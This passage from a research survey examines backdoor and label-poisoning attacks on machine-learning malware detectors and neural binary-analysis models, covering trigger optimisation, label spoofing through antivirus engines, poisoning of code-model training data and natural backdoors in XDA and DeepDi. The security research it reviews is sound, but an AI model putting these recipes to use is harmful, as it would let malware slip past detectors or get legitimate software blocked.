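The gap between editing features and editing real programs mattered less for this attack. Tian and colleagues limited themselves to 16 editable features and created the poison from files outside the training set, yet thirty poisoned files cut the network's accuracy on triggered malware to 0.018%. The modified programs also kept working more often than Severi and colleagues' had. After the changes, 88 of 100 harmless programs worked and still looked harmless, and 81 of 100 malicious ones behaved maliciously in the isolated environment, compared with 89 before.

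Android apps had less empty feature space, because each feature is either present or absent. Ten poisoned apps reduced accuracy to 53% with 4 features and to 0.47% with 32.

The attack's success depended heavily on the type of model. Poison that Tian and colleagues prepared on a neural network was relatively ineffective against a LightGBM tree ensemble, even with thousands of files. They attribute this to the way trees split data through a series of yes-or-no rules. This matters in practice because at least one large vendor, Kaspersky, has described using decision trees to check files before they run. The attacker also had to know which features the detector measured. Tian and colleagues admit this may be unrealistic for a commercial product, but suggest that an attacker could guess the best-known features and plant several backdoors.

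Some direct evidence supports their explanation in terms of empty space. When they merged rare values with neighbouring ones before training, small numbers of poisoned files no longer created a backdoor on EMBER, and clean accuracy stayed above 99%.

### Protecting only the attacker's own malware

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, pointed out that malware authors have little reason to create a backdoor that protects other people's malware. They designed one that activates only when two pieces appear together, hence the name. One piece is the trigger, and the other is a set of characteristics that one family of malware already shares.

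To find such a trigger $m$, they minimised

$$\lambda_1 L_T + \lambda_2 L_R + \lambda_3 L_B + \lambda_4 \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

The first term is low when the model classifies the attacker's own malware as benign after the trigger is added. The second is low when the model still detects other malware with the trigger, and the third when it still classifies harmless apps with the trigger as benign. The last term keeps the number of changed features small, and the $\lambda$ values set the balance between the terms. The best trigger and the poisoned model depend on each other, so the method improves each in turn on a local copy of the model. The attacker then discards the copy and uses the trigger to poison harmless apps.

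Yang and colleagues tested this on 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016. They ran the attack separately for ten malware families at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or about 100 apps. The attack success rate ranged from 74% to 98% and exceeded 90% for six of the families. The detector's performance on ordinary files barely changed.

The selectivity was much less consistent. For one family, the trigger also protected only 8.7% of other authors' malware, but for another it protected 66%. The attack was therefore sometimes only partly selective, though Yang and colleagues say this isn't a failure because the backdoor still escaped the detection methods they tried. Some triggers were also large, with between 17 and 47 features. An average app in the data had about 50, so adding the largest trigger could nearly double an app's features.

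Limiting the attacker to 10% of the training data weakened some attacks more than others. The success rate fell from 98% to 95% for one family and from 95% to 49% for another.

Putting these triggers into real apps poses a different problem than with Windows programs. To add a feature plausibly, Yang and colleagues copied working code from a harmless app, but that code often added other features too, so the actual trigger was the intended one plus these extra features. They chose the pieces of code that added the fewest extras and report that the attack remained effective, though slightly easier to detect.

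They base their claim of greater secrecy partly on a test of Severi and colleagues' attack. A detection method that examines whole models distinguished those backdoored models from clean ones with a score of 0.919, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That test used Windows files, tree ensembles and a 4% poisoning rate, while the Jigsaw Puzzle test used Android apps, neural networks and a 0.1% rate, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the secrecy came from protecting a single malware family.

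### Detectors that read raw bytes

Networks such as MalConv take a file's raw bytes as input, so an attacker doesn't have to work out which program would produce a given feature vector. It is relatively easy to add bytes in places that the program never uses, but harder to make them affect the network's output.

In *Lookin’ Out My Backdoor! Investigating Backdooring Attacks Against DL-driven Malware Detectors* (2023), D’Onghia, Di Cesare and colleagues first added the same random bytes to harmless files, then used those files to update a trained detector. Against MalConv, this clean-label attack succeeded at most 8.5% of the time, even when poisoned files made up 30% of the data. Its success rate reached 39.4% against AvastNet, another raw-byte network. When the attacker could also change the labels, a fixed trigger reached 91% on MalConv but somewhat reduced its accuracy on clean files.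 MalConv could learn such a trigger, but training on correctly labelled harmless files did too little to make it rely on one.

D'Onghia and colleagues suspected that MalConv was discarding the trigger. Each of its filters keeps only its strongest response in the file, so a weak response to the added bytes is lost. They defined the trigger as a set of unusually strong filter responses instead. They set the target for each chosen filter above its average response to both malicious and harmless files, so the target response was likely to be kept. Many byte sequences can produce the same responses, so the poisoned files need not share a string.

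This attack succeeded on all 4,000 triggered malware samples at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or a few dozen files, when the attacker had a complete copy of the network, including its learned weights. Keeping the weights secret made the attack much less effective. An attacker who knew only the network's design and trained a substitute on different malware had a success rate of 32% at a poisoning rate of 9%. With a fifth of the original training data, the success rate was 38% at a poisoning rate of 3%.

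They also noticed that the attack worked at slightly lower poisoning rates when the detector initially misclassified the poisoned harmless files as malware. These errors cause larger corrections during training, as in the simplified detector above.

RAMP, which Xin and colleagues published in September 2026, makes such files deliberately. The attacker takes a harmless program and repeatedly queries the current detector to find extra bytes that raise the program's score, the reverse of an evasion attack. The attacker then adds the trigger in a different part of the file and submits it. The antivirus engines still label the program benign although the detector finds it suspicious, so a detector trained on the file can fit the label by learning to associate the trigger with benign programs.

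Xin and colleagues tested RAMP on two networks that read raw bytes: MalConv and MalConvGCG, a later design by Raff and colleagues that relates distant parts of a file. Xin and colleagues took versions already trained on EMBER and fine-tuned them on 32,000 files. The table gives average attack success rates over five runs. The two RAMP columns differ in where the extra bytes go.

| Network and poisoning rate | Trigger alone | RAMP, existing unused space | RAMP, newly created space |
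|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, 1% | 5.5% | 73.0% | 65.4% |
| MalConv, 10% | 30.5% | 72.8% | 76.9% |
| MalConvGCG, 1% | 9.6% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| MalConvGCG, 10% | 26.7% | 45.6% | 37.6% |

RAMP greatly improved the attack on MalConv. The paper's summary gives a success rate of over 90% at a 1% poisoning rate, which is higher than these averages. The standard deviation between runs was about 20 percentage points. Against MalConvGCG at the same poisoning rate, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs.

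Combining RAMP with better triggers gave stronger results. One earlier attack uses a trigger optimised to make files look harmless. At a 1% poisoning rate, this attack succeeded against MalConvGCG 64.6% of the time on its own and over 99% of the time with RAMP. Some of these successes may again be evasion, because the success rate includes any triggered malicious files that would also have fooled an unpoisoned model. With another trigger, RAMP's two versions succeeded 1.8% and 82% of the time against the same network, so any single figure may not be typical.

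The attack counts as clean-label only if the poisoned files, which the detector scores as malware, still get a harmless label from the antivirus engines. Xin and colleagues tested this by submitting 100 poisoned harmless files from each version of the attack to VirusTotal. When the search started from random bytes, the detector gave the files an average malware score of about 0.85, but an average of only 0.5 engines flagged each file, and 1% of the files reached the five detections that EMBER2024 requires for a malicious label. When the search started from pieces of real malware, 97% reached that threshold, so most of the poisoned files would have been labeled malicious instead of harmless, as the attack requires.

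Their check that the programs still worked was less thorough. They confirmed that 1,000 files from each version had a valid structure but did not run them, reasoning that the changes should not affect behaviour. Severi et al. and Tian et al. both found that some modified programs failed when run. RAMP also needs repeated access to the detector's scores, not just its verdict of malicious or benign. A 1% poisoning rate in these experiments meant 320 files, and it isn't known whether 320 would be enough in an update with millions of files or whether the attacker would need tens of thousands.

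### Older data and negative results

Apart from RAMP, these attacks date from 2023 or earlier, and most of the files they used date from 2020 or earlier. Both programs and detectors have changed since. Tian and colleagues, for example, used the first EMBER data set and Android apps from 2017 to 2020, so their results don't show how well such small amounts of poison would work on current files.

A more direct challenge comes from a study accompanying Slaymish's online repository, *Malware Classifier Backdoor Attacks and Defenses*. The study, which has not been peer reviewed, concludes from 420 experiments with different poisoning rates, triggers and model designs that static malware classifiers are naturally quite resistant to backdoors.

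That is plausible for simple attacks. Fixed triggers in harmless files almost always failed against MalConv, and Xin and colleagues had similarly low success with a trigger alone. But the strength of the attacks tested matters more than the number that failed. D'Onghia and colleagues could have repeated their fixed-trigger test hundreds of times and wrongly concluded that MalConv was safe, since a different trigger fooled the same network every time. Natural resistance probably protects detectors from an attacker who adds an arbitrary pattern to whatever harmless files are available, but it is much less certain to stop one who can study the detector and choose both the trigger and the files to suit it.

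## Poisoned labels that make harmless software look malicious

The attacks described so far help malware get past a detector. An attacker may instead want the detector to block legitimate programs. A company might do this to a competitor's app, or a criminal might try to cause so many false alarms that people switch the detector off. Lan and colleagues suggest that a state could use such an attack to censor software in the name of national security.

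To make a malware detector flag harmless software, an attacker needs harmless files labeled malicious in the training data. The attacker can sometimes get them by fooling the antivirus engines that produce the labels.

### How one wrong verdict spreads

When malware labels come from antivirus engines' verdicts, a new detector trained on them can reproduce the engines' mistakes without anyone having examined the files. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026), for example, uses a malware collection whose type labels, such as "trojan" or "spyware", come from software that statistically combines many engines' verdicts. Combining verdicts can correct a mistake by one engine, but not one that most of them share.

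Antivirus engines sometimes share mistakes. Advanced Installer's *Antivirus Whitelisting Pains* describes how large antivirus vendors wrongly flag two or three of the company's files with every release. Smaller vendors then start flagging the files too, and stop once McAfee or Symantec withdraws its detection, even though Advanced Installer never contacted the smaller vendors. The company is guessing that the smaller vendors copy the larger ones, but others in the industry have suspected the same. Krebs on Security (2015) reported, based on interviews with the head of the Russian antivirus company Dr.Web, that Dr.Web and Kaspersky had each experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted their rivals' detections.

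Attackers have exploited these links. On 6 March 2013, someone poisoned Microsoft's automated systems, and the next day Microsoft wrongly flagged a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small utility program as malware. In *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, Jia and Batchelder say that Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours, but that they affected hundreds of thousands of customers. The slides for their talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (2013), mention thousands of specially crafted files and suspicious reports every month, and attackers who took advantage of the way vendors share samples.

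Kaspersky Lab (2015) said it had a similar problem in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused false detections at several companies, including Kaspersky. According to Reuters, Kaspersky's products wrongly flagged files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the Steam gaming platform. In the same report, unnamed former employees accused Kaspersky of running such a campaign against its rivals. Kaspersky denied this and said in 2015 that it was still unclear who was behind the uploads.

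These incidents are more than a decade old, and the automated systems involved may have generated detections without training a model on the bad files. They still show that attacks on the data behind antivirus verdicts have disrupted legitimate software.

### Making engines mislabel harmless apps

AndroVenom, an attack by Lan and colleagues, targets Android malware detectors. The attacker adds a piece of known malware to a harmless app. Antivirus engines recognise the piece and flag the app, even though the piece does nothing there. Anyone who uses the engines to label apps will then label this one as malware. Lan and colleagues call this label spoofing.

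The added piece does not change the features that Drebin, MaMaDroid and MalScan measure, so a detector trained on those features receives an ordinary app's feature vector with a malicious label. It can fit that label only by treating some of the app's normal characteristics as signs of malware. The attack has the same effect as flipping the label, but the attacker does not need access to the label.

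To test this on real engines, Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. All 160 were flagged, by an average of 13 out of 62 engines, although the paper's introduction gives an average of 20. As a control, they unpacked and rebuilt 20,284 apps without adding any malware, and no engine flagged them, so the added piece caused the detections. Thirteen detections would probably be enough for a malicious label in EMBER2024, but not in the first EMBER, which had a much higher threshold.

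The researchers then asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 apps. They simulated the poisoning itself, to avoid contaminating data that other people use.

### Making a detector noisier

Their main data set contained 41,098 apps from 2022 and 2023, about half of them malicious. They trained on 80% of these, or about 32,878 apps, and repeated each experiment with ten random splits. To simulate the attack, they relabelled randomly chosen harmless apps as malware. A poisoning rate of 1% meant relabelling 328 apps, or about 2% of the harmless apps in the training set.

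The table shows the share of malware that each detector caught when its threshold allowed a false positive rate of 0.1%. A random forest averages the results of many decision trees, each trained separately on a random sample of the data.

| Features and model | No poison | 1% poison | 5% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear classifier | 60.1% | 56.9% | 48.1% | 23.4% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 78.1% | 71.8% |
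| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 14.7% | 7.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 53.0% | 40.8% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 67.0% | 56.2% |

Lan and colleagues say that 1% poisoning can reduce performance by 15% at low false positive rates, but none of these results matches that figure. With 1% poisoning, the neural network had the largest drop, losing 11.6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the malware it had caught before. The boosted trees lost 1.3 points. At a false positive rate of 1%, the neural network lost 2 points.

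The figures at a 0.1% false positive rate are also imprecise. Each test set had about 4,150 harmless apps, so this rate allowed only about four false alarms, and the threshold depended on a handful of unusual apps. The neural network's detection rate had a standard deviation of 13.5 points between runs, which is larger than the average drop.

A vendor could instead keep detection constant and accept more false alarms. With detection fixed at 95%, 1% poisoning raised the neural network's false positive rate from 2.1% to 2.8%, or 7,000 more false alarms per million harmless apps. The boosted trees' rate rose from 0.6% to 0.7%.

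Some simple arithmetic helps explain why random mislabelling often does so little. Take a group of apps that look alike to the model, and let $p$ be the share that are really malicious. If the attacker relabels a share $a$ of the harmless apps as malicious and a share $b$ of the malicious ones as harmless, the share with malicious labels becomes

$$p' = p + a(1-p) - bp.$$

In Lan and colleagues' 1% experiment, $a$ was about 0.02 and $b$ was zero, so about 2% of the apps in an entirely harmless group would have malicious labels. A model that averaged over many similar apps would hardly change. The damage probably comes from models that fit individual mislabelled apps, because they give a high score to any harmless app that closely resembles a mislabelled one. The vendor then has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms rare, which lets more malware through.

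This could explain why the neural network suffered most. Lan and colleagues attribute the boosted trees' resistance to the way each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. This is probably not the whole reason, since correcting apparent errors can also mean fitting the wrong labels.

### Flipping labels across eight algorithms

Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023) compared more algorithms in an older experiment, *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, but they flipped labels in both directions. They used 216,352 Windows files and swapped the labels of 10% and then 20% of the training files in each class. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model but must be able to change labels directly. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test files.

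| Algorithm | Clean labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 97.4% | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 92.3% | 83.3% | 77.6% |
| Support vector machine (linear) | 92.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% |
| Random forest | 83.7% | 80.1% | 72.8% |
| Perceptron (linear) | 75.4% | 40.2% | 49.4% |
| Stochastic gradient descent (linear) | 73.0% | 72.4% | 62.7% |
| Neural network | 71.9% | 83.3% | 76.9% |
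| Decision tree | 59.7% | 51.9% | 40.3% |

The effect is clearest in nearest neighbours, which gives a file the most common label among the training files most similar to it. Its accuracy fell by about 15 points, presumably because it compared each file with only a few others. With enough similar files, the most common label would have stayed the same, because with $a = b = 0.2$ the formula gives $p' = 0.2 + 0.6p$, which is above one half exactly when $p$ is.

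The experiment shows that random label flips can harm several kinds of model, but it is less useful for ranking them. The neural network became more accurate after poisoning, and two of the linear models did better with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%. Aryal and colleagues also did little to tune the models. Their decision tree scored 99.96% on its training files but only 59.7% on the test files with clean labels, which is worse than always guessing the more common class (about 65%).

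Carefully chosen mislabelled files can do much more damage than random label flips. Košťál and Jureček studied the opposite attack, in which the aim is to get malware past a detector. When mislabelled samples of malware already modified to evade detection made up 0.5% of the training data, the evasion rate against the retrained classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%.

### Blocking one chosen app

An attacker who wants to block a particular program can concentrate wrong labels on software similar to it. In the targeted version of AndroVenom, the attacker makes slightly different copies of a legitimate app and gets antivirus engines to flag them all, so that most of the training examples closely resembling the app are labeled malicious. In the formula, $p'$ is close to 1 for this small group and unchanged for all other examples.

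Lan and colleagues chose TikTok as the target. They report that poisoning 0.015% of the training set was enough, and

$$0.00015 \times 32{,}878 \approx 4.9,$$

so the attack needed only five files. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, five copies made four of the five detectors flag the genuine app in every run. The neural network flagged it in 80% of runs. Overall malware detection at this threshold hardly changed.

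A stricter threshold helped some detectors more than others. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, five copies still made the MaMaDroid detector flag TikTok in 90% of runs and the MalScan detector in 80%. The boosted trees never flagged it with five copies, but did in 30% of runs with ten and in all runs with 500. The linear classifier never flagged it, even with 1,000 copies. The neural network flagged it in 20% to 60% of runs, with no clear relation to the number of copies.

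These results are for a single app, and Lan and colleagues created the copies by editing feature vectors instead of building real apps. Genuine versions of TikTok in the training data, correctly labelled as benign, might weaken the attack. A vendor could exempt well-known apps by checking their developers' digital signatures, which an attacker's copies would lack. A small developer's app is less likely to be exempt, so it would probably be an easier target.

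### The ransomware variants on VirusTotal

Someone has also flooded VirusTotal, a virus-sharing platform, with near-copies of malware. In a 2020 case listed in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, McAfee's threat researchers noticed an unusual increase in reports of one ransomware family (ransomware locks a victim's files and demands payment). They found that many samples had appeared on VirusTotal within a short time. All had the same compile time and equivalent text strings, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Someone had used a tool to create mutated variants of one original file.

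Several vendors classified the variants as that ransomware family even though some would not run. MITRE says in its summary that the variants were not always executable, but in its list of the attack's steps it says that most won't run. A file that can't run can't lock anyone's files, so its label describes only what its code resembles.

MITRE also states that the variants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise this family, but it doesn't report any model's performance before and after the poisoning. Its record doesn't identify the uploader, give a motive or cite further references. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats MITRE's description almost word for word, so it isn't independent confirmation.

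These files would not necessarily have made a detector worse. AndroVenom's copies resemble a legitimate app, but these variants resembled real ransomware, so a model trained on them would have learned mostly from ransomware code. The uploader might have wanted to poison a model, or might only have been testing which changes the engines still detected. The case is good evidence that someone can quickly get many artificial files labelled as malware, but weak evidence that this has damaged a machine-learning model.

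### What false alarms cost

Developers can lose customers when a detector blocks their software. *The problem with false alarms*, by the independent testing laboratory AV-Comparatives, points out that people won't trust a program after their antivirus product flags it as malicious. The harm can also spread to other companies. Advanced Installer's customers include its components in their own installers, so a false detection of one component can block those customers' products too.

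Developers also can't easily persuade users that a detection is wrong. text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026), a blog post about Microsoft Defender and similar products, advises people to take extreme care before concluding that a detection is a false positive, because attackers work hard to make malware look legitimate. This advice is sensible, but it also makes people less likely to believe an honest developer.

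In the worst case, a false alarm can make a computer unusable. In April 2010, an update from a major antivirus vendor wrongly identified a Windows XP system file as malware. AV-Comparatives doesn't describe this as an attack, but poisoning that caused the same mistake could do similar harm.

Vendors are under pressure to avoid false alarms because testers count them. AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025) notes that a product can easily get a high malware score if it tolerates false positives. A vendor with a poisoned model may therefore have to either miss more malware or block more legitimate files, and it may not notice the attack. Security executives told Reuters that the damage from such attacks is hard to assess because antivirus software makes false detections for many reasons, and companies often catch these errors after only a few customers have noticed.

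False alarms also use up analysts' time. Weaver (2015), in *False positives costly to businesses*, reports a survey in which companies spent an average of $1.3 million and nearly 21,000 hours a year on false security alerts. The survey is old, and Damballa, a breach-detection company, paid for it. Companies received about 17,000 malware alerts in a typical week and considered only 19% of them reliable. That leaves roughly 716,000 unreliable alerts a year, so 21,000 hours would allow less than two minutes for each. Analysts presumably ignored many of them, and are more likely to ignore a real attack if poisoning adds more false alarms.

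## Binary reverse engineering with neural networks and how its models can be misled

An analyst who investigates an alarm usually has the compiled program but not its source code. Neural networks can now do parts of the analyst's work. Researchers have found many ways to mislead these networks, but nearly all are forms of evasion. Very few published experiments involve poisoning their training data.

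### What compilation discards

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor. The processor doesn't need the programmers' comments, the names of functions and variables, or most information about types, such as whether a value is a whole number or an address in memory. Developers often release a stripped binary, a compiled program without these names and types. Programmers divide their code into functions, each of which does one job, but in a stripped binary the functions form one long sequence of bytes with no marked boundaries.

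Compilers also rewrite code to make it faster. Bundt, Davinroy and colleagues (2023), in *Black-box Attacks Against Neural Binary Function Detection*, give the example of a function that adds two numbers after checking whether either is zero. Without optimisation, it compiles to more than a dozen instructions. With strong optimisation, the compiler removes the checks because they don't affect the result, and produces only two instructions, one to add and one to return the sum, from which nobody could tell that the programmer had written any checks.

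An analyst tries to recover as much of this as possible. They first find the instructions and the functions they belong to, then work out what kinds of values each function takes, whether it matches any known code, and what it is for. Mistakes carry over from one step to the next, since an analyst can't name or compare a function that the tools never found.

### Finding functions and their arguments

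A model that finds function boundaries takes a program's bytes or instructions and gives each position one of three labels. Bundt and colleagues write this as

$$F(b, i) \in \{\text{S}, \text{E}, \text{N}\},$$

where $b$ is the program, $i$ is a position in it, and the labels stand for the start of a function, its end, and neither.

In 2015, Shin and colleagues used two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. One network read the bytes forwards and the other backwards, so each label could depend on the bytes before and after it. XDA, from 2021, uses a transformer on 512 bytes at a time. Its developers first train it to fill in hidden bytes from the surrounding ones, then fine-tune it to label boundaries.

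DeepDi, a commercial tool introduced in 2022, first decodes every instruction the bytes could contain. Many of these candidates are wrong, because instructions vary in length and decoding from a different byte gives different results. A neural network that models the relations between instructions then discards the wrong ones. To find function starts, DeepDi proposes candidates using rules, and a small network judges each one from the three instructions on either side. Its developers reported an average F1 score of 98.6%. F1 combines the share of real function starts that the tool finds with the share of its reported starts that are real. They also said the rules miss functions with unfamiliar opening instructions.

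Once a tool has found a function, another model can predict its signature, meaning the number and types of its arguments. EKLAVYA (2017) turns each instruction into a list of learned numbers and passes the sequence through a recurrent network. StateFormer (2021) uses a transformer for the same task. These predictions are possible because compilers follow conventions, such as passing the third argument in a particular register, one of the processor's small internal storage slots.

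### Searching for a known vulnerability

Binary code similarity detection scores how likely two compiled functions are to do the same thing. Most models convert each function into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers. Training brings the embeddings of matching functions close together and pushes the others apart. Some models, such as SAFE, process the instructions in order, like words in a sentence. Others, such as Gemini, use the control-flow graph, a map of which blocks of code can run after which.

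The usual way to compare embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a router's firmware, its built-in software, contains a function with a known vulnerability. The numbers here are invented, and real embeddings are much longer. The search tool converts the vulnerable function into the embedding $q = (2, 1, 2)$. It then finds 4,000 functions in the firmware, converts each one, and ranks them by their similarity to $q$. The firmware does contain the vulnerable function, compiled with different settings, and its embedding is $(2, 2, 1)$. The similarity is

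$$\frac{2 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1}{3 \cdot 3} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.89.$$

If the tool reports every function with a similarity above 0.80, the company finds the vulnerability. But if the compiler had arranged the code differently and the embedding were $(2, -1, 2)$, the similarity would be $7/9$, or about 0.78, and the tool would not report the function.

Lowering the cut-off to 0.75 would catch this copy, but it might also flag unrelated functions. If 1% of the firmware's functions scored above 0.75, someone would have 40 to check by hand. A company could instead check only the 20 highest-ranked functions, but it would miss a copy ranked 30th. With either method, firmware with a missed match looks the same as firmware without the vulnerability, so nobody has a reason to check it again.

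### Names and source code

A name-prediction model takes the instructions of a function and produces a few words that describe it, such as "send request". Artuso, Di Luna and colleagues (2019), in *In Nomine Function*, used language-processing methods, including transformers, on nearly 9 million functions from more than 22,000 programs. David, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Neural Reverse Engineering of Stripped Binaries using Augmented Control Flow Graphs*, focused on the calls a function makes to other functions and the possible order of those calls. Their models improved on existing methods by 28%. The more recent *AGNOMIN* (2025) aims to predict names regardless of the type of processor.

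Decompilation turns machine code back into something like source code. Traditional decompilers, such as Ghidra, mostly apply rules written by experts, and their output is more often correct than readable. A language model can instead translate the instructions, or a traditional decompiler's rough output, into code with sensible names and a familiar structure. Developers can train such a model on pairs of source functions and their compiled versions. The model's output may look like code a programmer would write but behave differently from the original program, and its readability makes the difference harder to notice.

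### Agents that analyse whole files

Language models can also operate reverse engineering tools themselves. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (2025) introduced a prototype agent that reverse engineers a file without information about its origin and decides whether it is malicious. Ordinary tools first identify the file type and reconstruct the control-flow graph. The language model then analyzes the important functions, calling decompilers and other software as needed, and records a summary of each finding. Before giving a verdict, it can use a validator to check its report's claims against this record and statements from human experts.

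Microsoft tested Ire on public Windows drivers, where its precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was 0.98 and its recall (the share of malicious files it caught) was 0.83. In a harder test on nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated systems could classify, precision was 0.89, recall was only 0.26, and the false positive rate was 4%.

These three figures are consistent only if about 55% of the hard files were malicious, so Ire missed roughly 1,600 malicious files. The precision of 0.89 depends on malware being that common and would be far lower among the files on an ordinary computer. Ire is better suited to files that other systems have already flagged as suspicious, which is how Microsoft used it in this test. Microsoft's *Project Ire*, an undated project page, says the agent will ship inside Defender as Binary Analyzer. The page gives the results for drivers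 but not those for the hard files.

Ire also made the kind of mistake an attacker might want to cause. In a program built to disable antivirus software, it wrongly described one function as a defence against debugging. The validator flagged the claim as unsupported, and the verdict was still correct because the rest of the evidence was strong. Microsoft later fixed the problem by changing the decompiler's rules.

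### Where the training data come from

Developers of these models can label their data with a compiler instead of antivirus engines. They compile open-source programs and have the compiler record where each function starts, what it is called and which types it uses. They save this information as the labels, remove it from the programs, and train the model to predict it. For models that judge whether functions are similar, two compiled functions count as a match if they came from the same source function.

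In *EXHIB*, Fan, Won and colleagues (2026) compiled 181 open-source projects into a data set with 1.6 million functions in its standard part. They used three processor architectures in 32-bit and 64-bit versions, eight compiler versions and five optimisation levels. If every combination were used, one source function would become 240 training examples. That could help a poisoner, who would write one function that the developers would then compile into many examples. The poisoning rate would stay about the same because clean functions would multiply too, but fine-tuning experiments with language models suggest that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

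Attackers could most easily reach this data through public repositories. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) describes an attacker who publishes poisoned code, proposes changes to popular projects, posts snippets on forums, and inflates a project's stars and forks so that more people use it. The paper covers models that analyze source code, but developers of binary-analysis models collect programs from similar places.

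The attacker's control over the labels depends on the task. In name prediction, whoever writes a function also names it, so an attacker could give many harmful-looking functions harmless names, which the compiler would copy into the training labels. This makes altered-label attacks much easier than in malware detection. For function boundaries, the compiler determines the labels, so an attacker who can only contribute source code would have to mount a clean-label attack.

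Build tools give an attacker more control. A corrupted compiler could record false boundaries or types for every program it processed, or add a trigger to selected ones. Corrupting a compiler would be hard, and an attacker who could do it would probably have more valuable targets than a reverse-engineering model. An attacker could also poison the training data of a pretrained model, which several tools may share. In one set of experiments, five of the 15 models used instruction embeddings from the same pretrained transformer, so poisoning its training data could affect all five. The language models in decompilers and agents are similarly exposed to any poisoned text or code in their training data.

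Compilation also makes poisoning harder. It removes comments and variable names, and optimisation may turn two different pieces of source code into the same instructions, so a trigger that works on source code may not survive in the binary. To poison a binary-analysis model, an attacker would have to find source code that reliably produces the intended pattern under many different compiler settings.

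### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Models trained on clean data already make mistakes that resemble the effects of poisoning. Fan and colleagues compared nine similarity models without an attacker, using AUC, the probability that a model scores a matching pair above a pair that doesn't match. AUC was generally 10% to 20% lower on firmware than on the standard programs, and it was 20% to 30% lower on independently written solutions to the same programming problem, where the functions do the same thing but share no source code. Earlier tests had mostly compared recompiled versions of familiar open-source programs, so their results probably overstate how well a search of real firmware would work.

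In *PELICAN* (2023), Zhang, Tao and colleagues looked for short instruction patterns that made clean models fail on many different functions. They call these patterns natural backdoors, but the name is a little misleading, since nobody planted them and using one is a form of evasion. Unlike in most evasion, the attacker finds one pattern and reuses it instead of searching for a new change for each program.

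The researchers had to find instructions that would both fool the model and be valid code. Their dictionary contained 119,640 instructions, and trying every combination of three would have meant about $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ tests. They used a weighted mixture instead,

$$t = \sum_j \gamma_j \, d(j), \qquad \gamma_j \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \gamma_j = 1,$$

where $d(j)$ is the model's numerical representation of instruction $j$. A processor can't run a mixture of instructions, but the weights can change smoothly, so the researchers could calculate which adjustments would increase the model's errors. They then took the instructions with the largest weights as candidates for the trigger.

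For most tasks, software then rewrote part of each function so that it included the trigger and still did the same job. This was harder than adding the instructions where they would never run, but analysts have tools that remove unused code. When Zhang and colleagues ran altered programs, at least 87% of the trigger instructions executed. All the altered programs passed their tests when the researchers had the source code, and 93.3% did when they had only the binary.

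They tested the method on 15 models across five tasks, which covered boundaries, signatures, names, similarity and how a program had been compiled. The attack success rate here is the share of functions that a model got right before the change and wrong after it. It averaged 64% with one trigger instruction, 86% with three and 95% with seven. The table gives results for seven of the models with three trigger instructions. Each score is the model's usual measure of accuracy for that task. In-nomine is a name-prediction model from Artuso and colleagues.

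| Task and model | Score before | Score after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function boundaries, XDA | 99.4% | 1.7% | 98.3% |
| Signatures, StateFormer | 96.6% | 21.7% | 77.5% |
| Signatures, EKLAVYA | 70.3% | 12.9% | 84.4% |
| Names, In-nomine | 34.0% | 10.8% | 68.3% |
| Compiler settings, S2V | 73.1% | 19.5% | 73.7% |
| Similarity, Trex | 91.1% | 9.5% | 89.9% |
| Similarity, SAFE | 89.3% | 5.2% | 94.4% |

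A three-instruction change often required changes to the surrounding code too. The edits averaged 11% of a function's length, and 35% for StateFormer, whose test functions were short. The researchers also tested a simpler attack on the boundary models, placing trigger bytes between functions, where the program would never execute them.

Most of these tests assumed that the attacker had a copy of the model. This is plausible for tools that run on an analyst's own computer, and a copy of a different model may sometimes be enough. Zhang and colleagues used a trigger they had found on XDA against DeepDi, whose internals they could not inspect. DeepDi's average F1 score for finding functions fell from 91.64% to 16.67%. Its developers acknowledged the problem and began working on a fix.

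### How clean data can teach a bad rule

One of EKLAVYA's triggers shows where these weaknesses come from. This ordinary instruction copies the third argument into a register where other functions won't overwrite it. Compilers often produce it in functions whose third argument is an integer, and rarely elsewhere, so EKLAVYA learned to treat the instruction as a sign of an integer third argument, even when the instruction had another purpose.

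Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of bias with a ratio. Let $n$ be the number of training functions and $n_a$ the number in the class the attacker wants the model to predict. If the trigger occurs in $k_1$ functions of that class and $k_2$ others, the ratio is

$$R = \frac{k_1 / n_a}{k_2 / (n - n_a)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the instruction is equally common inside and outside the class, so it gives the model no useful information. In the models and classes tested, attacks tended to succeed more often when $R$ was higher.

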